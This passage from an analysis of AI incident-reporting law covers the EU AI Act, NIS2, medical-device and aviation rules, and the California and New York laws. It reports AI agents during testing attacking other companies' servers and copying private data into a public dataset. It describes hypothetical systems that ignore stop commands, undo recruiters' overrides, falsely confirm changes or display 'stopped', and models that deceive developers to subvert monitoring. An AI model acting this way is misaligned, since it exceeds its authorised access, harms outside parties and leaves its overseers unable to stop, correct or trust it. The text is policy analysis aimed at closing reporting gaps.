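A better argument rests on the exemption's purpose, which is to let a company experiment freely while its work affects nobody else. Lawmakers withheld the exemption from real-world tests because those can affect outsiders. Attacking another company's servers is not testing in any ordinary sense, even if the agents were trying to complete a test. In MLex (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

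The Commission, however, told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support. It would exempt a model used purely internally only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and even then models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But under the Act's definitions, placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone else, and a recital cannot change those definitions.

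Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Under Recital 115, they should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use" of a model. These passages show that lawmakers considered development, but the wording most naturally fits a model that the company later releases and barely addresses one it never releases.

The July incident is easier to bring within the Act because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already on sale. OpenAI described only the other, a research prototype, as "pre-release". If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, the tests did not come before its release, and Article 2(8) would not exempt them. GPT-5.6 Sol played the smaller part, but its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

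The Act alone requires a report only if the incident also led to a listed harm. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure failed. The most plausible ground is point (c), because taking private data could breach data-protection law if it included personal data about people whom that law protects. OpenAI had a simpler ground for reporting, because it signed the Code in 2025 and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

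The next incident could involve an unreleased model that acts alone and causes no listed harm. The wording of the Act would then favour the exemption, and the Commission would need a court to accept its broad interpretation of market placement. This is unfortunate, because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption were that broad. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that US state laws arguably did not require disclosure either, and recommends reporting rules that cover unreleased models.

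### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. The first requests to leading providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and external evaluation and monitoring.

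In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

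OpenAI's main remedy after July was to extend the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If newer models reveal less in that reasoning, the same monitors will catch less, and a provider may not become aware of an incident in time to report it. The provider would then have to rely more on monitors that check a model's actions.

By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The July attacks took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so a company could contest a fine for a reporting failure that ended before then. It could not use that defence for a misleading answer to a request made in November.

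Some lawyers doubt that these powers are strong enough. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. Article 93 goes slightly further by letting the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for refusing is again a fine.

### When a high-risk system inherits the behaviour

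A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model remains responsible for the whole tool. If the model undoes recruiters' changes, the tool fails Article 14 and the software company must correct it, even though it may have no access to the model's weights or training data. It therefore depends on the model's provider for information. In the recruitment case, the duties to inform would run as follows:

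| Who informs | Whom | About what | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail chain | Software company and national authority | A risk or a serious incident | Article 26(5) |
| Software company | National authority | A risk or a serious incident | Articles 20 and 73 |
| Model provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(c) |
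| Model provider | Software company | The model's capabilities and limitations, and whatever else the contract requires | Articles 53(1)(b) and 25(4) |
| Software company | Model provider | Only what the contract requires | None in the Act |

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. A company that builds a high-risk system on a free general-purpose model therefore needs an agreement with the model's developer, even if the two have had no previous contact. Article 25 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, so companies have about a year to negotiate.

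The amended Article 25(2) would apply if the software company had instead turned a finished general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool and so become the provider. If the chatbot's original provider knows that the chatbot sometimes confirms changes it has not made, this behaviour is, on any sensible reading, one of the known limitations that the original provider must disclose.

The original Act released a first provider from its duty to cooperate if that provider had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company planning to adapt a chatbot should first check the terms of use for such a statement. Article 25(2) also covers only finished AI systems, so a company that builds on a bare model has to rely on its contract and on the documentation that Article 53(1)(b) requires.

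These duties leave gaps. Article 55(1)(c) applies only to models with systemic risk, so the provider of a smaller model has no duty to report incidents under it. If the model is also open-source, Article 53(2) exempts its provider from the documentation duty too. When a provider does report an incident to the AI Office, neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anyone to warn the other companies that use the same model. They may learn of the problem only when the provider updates its documentation.

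A rare fault is especially likely to go unnoticed. Suppose 200 companies build hiring tools on one model, recruiters enter 100 overrides a month in each tool, and the model undoes one override in 5,000. Each company would see a failure about once every four years and might reasonably dismiss it as a glitch. Across all 200 tools, the model would undo about four overrides a month. Only the model's provider can see that pattern, and only if its customers report their failures. The Code requires signatories to give downstream developers a clear channel for reporting incidents (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but the Act does not oblige those developers to use it.

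Both routes can also miss a fault that the model's provider discovers first. If the provider's own tests show that the model sometimes reports that it has stopped when it has not, this is a near miss, and the provider has no deadline for reporting it. The software company can't report a fault it doesn't know about, so its tool may stay in use until an applicant loses an interview because of the fault.

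A good written agreement can close much of this gap. It should require each company to tell the other within a day or so if the model misreports its actions or works around a control, even if no one has been harmed. It should also require the model provider to notify the software company before changing the model and to keep the old version available for investigation, because an unannounced update could destroy the evidence that Article 73(6) is meant to protect.

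The agreement should also state which safeguards come with the model. In tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A company that replaces these with its own cannot assume the same reduction, so it needs to repeat its override and stop tests in the finished product.

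## Reporting danger before harm: other laws and the monitoring plan

A contract can require a model provider and its customer to warn each other about a fault that hasn't harmed anyone, but it doesn't make either of them tell a public authority. Several other laws require companies to report dangerous events before anyone is hurt.

### How other laws define a reportable event

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries and divided the path to harm into stages. A fault in the grid controller's stop function is a hazard, meaning a dangerous condition of the system. The fault creates a dangerous situation when the controller runs while a line is close to overload. If the controller then keeps running after an operator sends a stop command, that is a near miss when no harm follows and a harm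 event when harm does. Article 73 of the AI Act covers only harm events.

Medical-device law requires reporting earlier, including when no one has been harmed. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), defines a serious incident as one that "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. If an infusion pump ignores a stop command and a nurse unplugs it in time, the manufacturer must normally report the event. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

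Two laws on essential services also cover potential harm. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, counts an incident as significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption" of a company's services. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted to keep essential services running, requires reports of incidents that "have the potential to significantly disrupt" those services. Its basic definition of an incident includes potential disruption, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the directive.

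Aviation law is the broadest. Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Pilots, air traffic controllers and engineers must report the more significant occurrences within 72 hours, and their employers generally may not punish them for honest mistakes they report.

The OECD's category of AI hazards also covers near misses, but it creates no duty to report them.

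| Law or framework | Operative words | An ignored stop command that harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | "leads to" | Not reportable, unless it breaches fundamental-rights obligations |
| Medical Device Regulation | "might have led or might lead" | Reportable if the system is a medical device |
| NIS2 | "capable of causing" | Reportable by the network company if the possible disruption is severe |
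| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | "have the potential to" | Reportable by a designated critical entity, unless NIS2 already covers the matter |
| Regulation 376/2014 | "could endanger" | Reportable if it affects aviation safety |
| OECD framework | "could plausibly lead to" | A hazard, with no duty to report |

### Which law would catch the grid case

NIS2 is the most likely to apply. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and it does not require an attacker. A display that shows "stopped" while load commands go out arguably compromises the integrity of the controller's status data. The network company would then have to judge whether the failure could have caused severe disruption. It could have if the controller was shifting load between lines close to overload, but probably not if it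 was only delaying a few water heaters when demand was low.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is a weaker basis because it binds only companies that a member state has identified as critical and does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers.

Besides the early warnings, NIS2 requires a final report that includes the likely root cause, within a month of the incident notification. The network company can't identify a fault in someone else's code, so it would need help from the controller's provider. The provider could also notify the cybersecurity team directly, because Article 30 of NIS2 lets organisations outside the directive's scope report significant incidents and near misses voluntarily. Voluntary reporting creates no additional obligations for the organisation under NIS2.

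The recruitment case has no comparable second reporting route. A retail chain may fall outside NIS2, and 60 failed overrides are unlikely to disrupt its services.

### Deception as a reportable event in California and New York

Two US states have laws that mention deceptive AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

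Both laws list the same four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth requires no harm, but it has several conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

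"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an autonomous cyberattack or evading the control of the developer or user.

The exception for evaluations is sensible. A developer that deliberately elicits deception from a model during an evaluation has learned something useful and shouldn't have to file an emergency report each time. The other conditions are harder to defend. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer often can't tell without more information whether a model was deceptive or whether an event shows increased risk. An incident report is meant to produce that information, so the law should not require the developer to have it first.

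Doubts about the four conditions also compound. If a developer is 80% sure that each condition holds, and its doubts are independent, it is only 41% sure that all four do (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). It could reasonably decide not to report an event even though each condition, taken alone, is probably met.

New York's wording eases this problem a little, because its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. But even in New York, the developer must at least reasonably believe that every condition is met.

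Both states require a report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty could cover many more events because the reports require so little. They propose that deception or loss of control alone should be enough to require a report, and that the duty should also cover unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security measures.

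A second reporting channel in both laws could reveal near misses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must address the risk of a model circumventing oversight. However, neither law sets a minimum standard for these assessments, and Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report what their assessments find can encourage them to assess less.

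Neither law would cover the grid case. Both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the grid controller almost certainly needed far fewer. Even if the controller ran on such a model, the deception rule would not apply, because it protects only the developer's own controls and monitoring, and the controller's display misled the operators.

### Whether companies should have to report near misses

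In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system for aviation, run by NASA, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

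AI systems sold to many customers have the same weakness. If 500 control rooms together send the grid controller 26,000 stop commands a year and one in 1,000 fails, no control room will see enough failures to notice a pattern. If one failed stop in 50 causes a listed harm, the first report under Article 73 would come after about two years on average, by which time about 50 stops would have failed. If companies had to report every failed stop, the authority would typically hear of the first one within about two weeks.

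The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* names this kind of early warning as an aim of incident reporting. Other duties in the Act already provide some early warning, since providers and deployers must notify the authority when a system presents a risk. But a provider can decide, perhaps wrongly, that a single failure shows no such risk. Article 20 also sets no deadline in days, and although the authority must notify the Commission of serious incidents, it does not have to forward every risk notice.

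The most common objection to requiring reports of danger before harm is that authorities would receive too many trivial reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million medical-device reports a year, including reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. No agency could investigate each of these individually, and since 2018 the FDA has let manufacturers report many malfunctions in quarterly summaries.

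A large number of reports can still be useful if computers can count and compare them. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. With records that complete, officials can work out where and how often collisions happen. But a pilot usually notices a collision, whereas a recruiter who sees a false confirmation doesn't know there is anything to report.

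A more serious objection is that a reporting duty could discourage providers from checking their systems. If providers must report every failed override they find, one that checks all its overrides will file more reports than one that checks five a week, and the first provider's tool will look worse. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because people who fear a penalty are less willing to volunteer what they know. NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive partly address this by providing that notification doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. The AI Act contains no such assurance for incident reports. Article 99(7) only requires authorities to consider, when they set a fine, whether the company itself notified them of the infringement.

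The third difficulty is vague terms. Almost any malfunction "might have led" to harm if enough else had gone wrong. Aviation law reduces this uncertainty by listing specific reportable events, such as an aircraft or vehicle entering a runway without clearance. The person reporting doesn't have to estimate how close the aircraft came to a collision.

The same approach would suit AI oversight. A duty to report failed stop commands and false "stopped" displays would be fairly clear and would produce few reports. For failed overrides, authorities instead need to know when the rate rises. If recruiters enter 20,000 overrides a month across 200 hiring tools, one in 1,000 fails, and each failure is reported individually, authorities would receive 240 reports a year about failures that may be within acceptable limits.

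Medical-device law already has such a rule. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not serious, if these could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They set out the statistical method and observation period in their monitoring plans.

### Triggers for the monitoring plan

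An AI provider can adopt much of this approach without a change in the law. Under Article 72, as amended in 2026, a provider's post-market monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for the plan, but must publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027.

The triggers below would have detected both faults, which a plan with only a general commitment to "monitor human oversight" would have missed. The numbers are illustrative, and each provider should derive its own from its risk assessment.

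| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed stop | One load command more than 10 seconds after a stop command, outside a documented wind-down | Cut off the controller by independent means, copy the evidence and warn all customers that day |
| False status | One case in which the display reads "stopped" while substations still receive commands | Tell every control room not to rely on the display |
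| Override not carried out | One failure in a weekly sample of 100 confirmed overrides; a second in the same sample | Investigate the first; after a second, hide the ranking and check past overrides |
| Slower stops | More than 1% of stops in a month take over 5 seconds | Find the cause before stops begin to fail |
| Missing records | A gap of more than one minute in the log while the system is running | Compare the period with outside records |

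The threshold for a failed stop is a single event because stops are rare and a failure can be dangerous. Overrides are more common, so the plan has to distinguish systematic faults from isolated ones. If the provider accepts a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tool failing at that rate would still show at least one failure in about 10% of weekly samples, but two or more in only about 0.5%, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate rose to 2%, the chance of seeing two or more failures in a weekly sample would be about 60% in the first week, and the chance of this happening at least once within three weeks would be about 93%.

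Software can also check every override by reading the ranking back from the database after each change. In the recruitment case, staff entered about 13 overrides per working day, so this check would have had an 88% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. The weekly sample is still useful if someone compares it with the retail chain's interview lists, because the automatic check might share an error with the tool.

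The plan should count stops near overload separately from other stops. It should also draw on more than one source. In the wildlife study that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. For a hiring tool, complaints from rejected applicants could likewise supply reports or add details to them.

Providers will need their customers' help. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider for the purposes of Article 72. The grid provider can therefore write in the instructions that control rooms must tell it about every failed stop within an hour, whether or not anyone was harmed. This would give the provider a near-miss reporting system across all its customers, though the authority would not automatically receive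 the reports.

Each response should also name the person who decides whether the system still conforms, whether it presents a risk and whether a serious incident has occurred. That person should record the answers and the time on the same day, in case an authority later asks when the provider became aware of the incident.

A vague monitoring plan offers a provider little protection if the data show a fault, because Article 20 applies when the provider has reason to consider its system non-conforming. Some lawyers may still dislike precise triggers, because ignoring one leaves a record of the provider's failure, and an authority could treat the threshold as the provider's admission of what counts as unacceptable. A greater danger is that providers will set lax thresholds to avoid triggering them, so authorities should ask how a provider chose its numbers.

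### What reform would cost

**Wider guidance** is the easiest option because it would take some staff time but no new legislation. The Commission could include oversight triggers in its monitoring template and explain when a failed stop shows that a system presents a risk. The 2026 amendment also added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission could tell deployers when to suspend a system and notify the authority. But guidance can't make a near miss count as a serious incident, and a provider could ignore a voluntary template.

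**A voluntary channel** could follow Article 30 of NIS2 and let authorities deal with mandatory reports first. An authority could accept voluntary reports now, but a binding promise not to use them against the company would probably need legislation. People may be more willing to report to a body that can't fine them, as US pilots do when they report to NASA, but a separate body would need its own budget and experts. It might also need several channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the US aviation regulator, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Careful companies would probably report the most, so the reports could reveal new kinds of fault but not how common they are.

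**Amending the definition** would be the most effective option and the most expensive. Restoring "might have led" to Article 3(49) would in principle cover the grid case, but also many minor malfunctions. Authorities would have to hire people to read the reports, and companies would have to pay lawyers to decide which events qualify. A narrower amendment could add one more reportable event, the failure of a stop function during use or a false report that the system has stopped. Failed overrides could fall under a separate duty to report rising failure rates, modelled on Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation.

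Lawmakers would also have to amend Article 73(9), because under the draft guidance's interpretation it would exempt the grid provider even if the definition covered failed stops. Parliament and the Council took about eight months to pass the 2026 amendment, which they treated as urgent. If they don't treat this change as urgent, the natural time to make it is the Commission's first general review of the Act, due by 2 August 2029.
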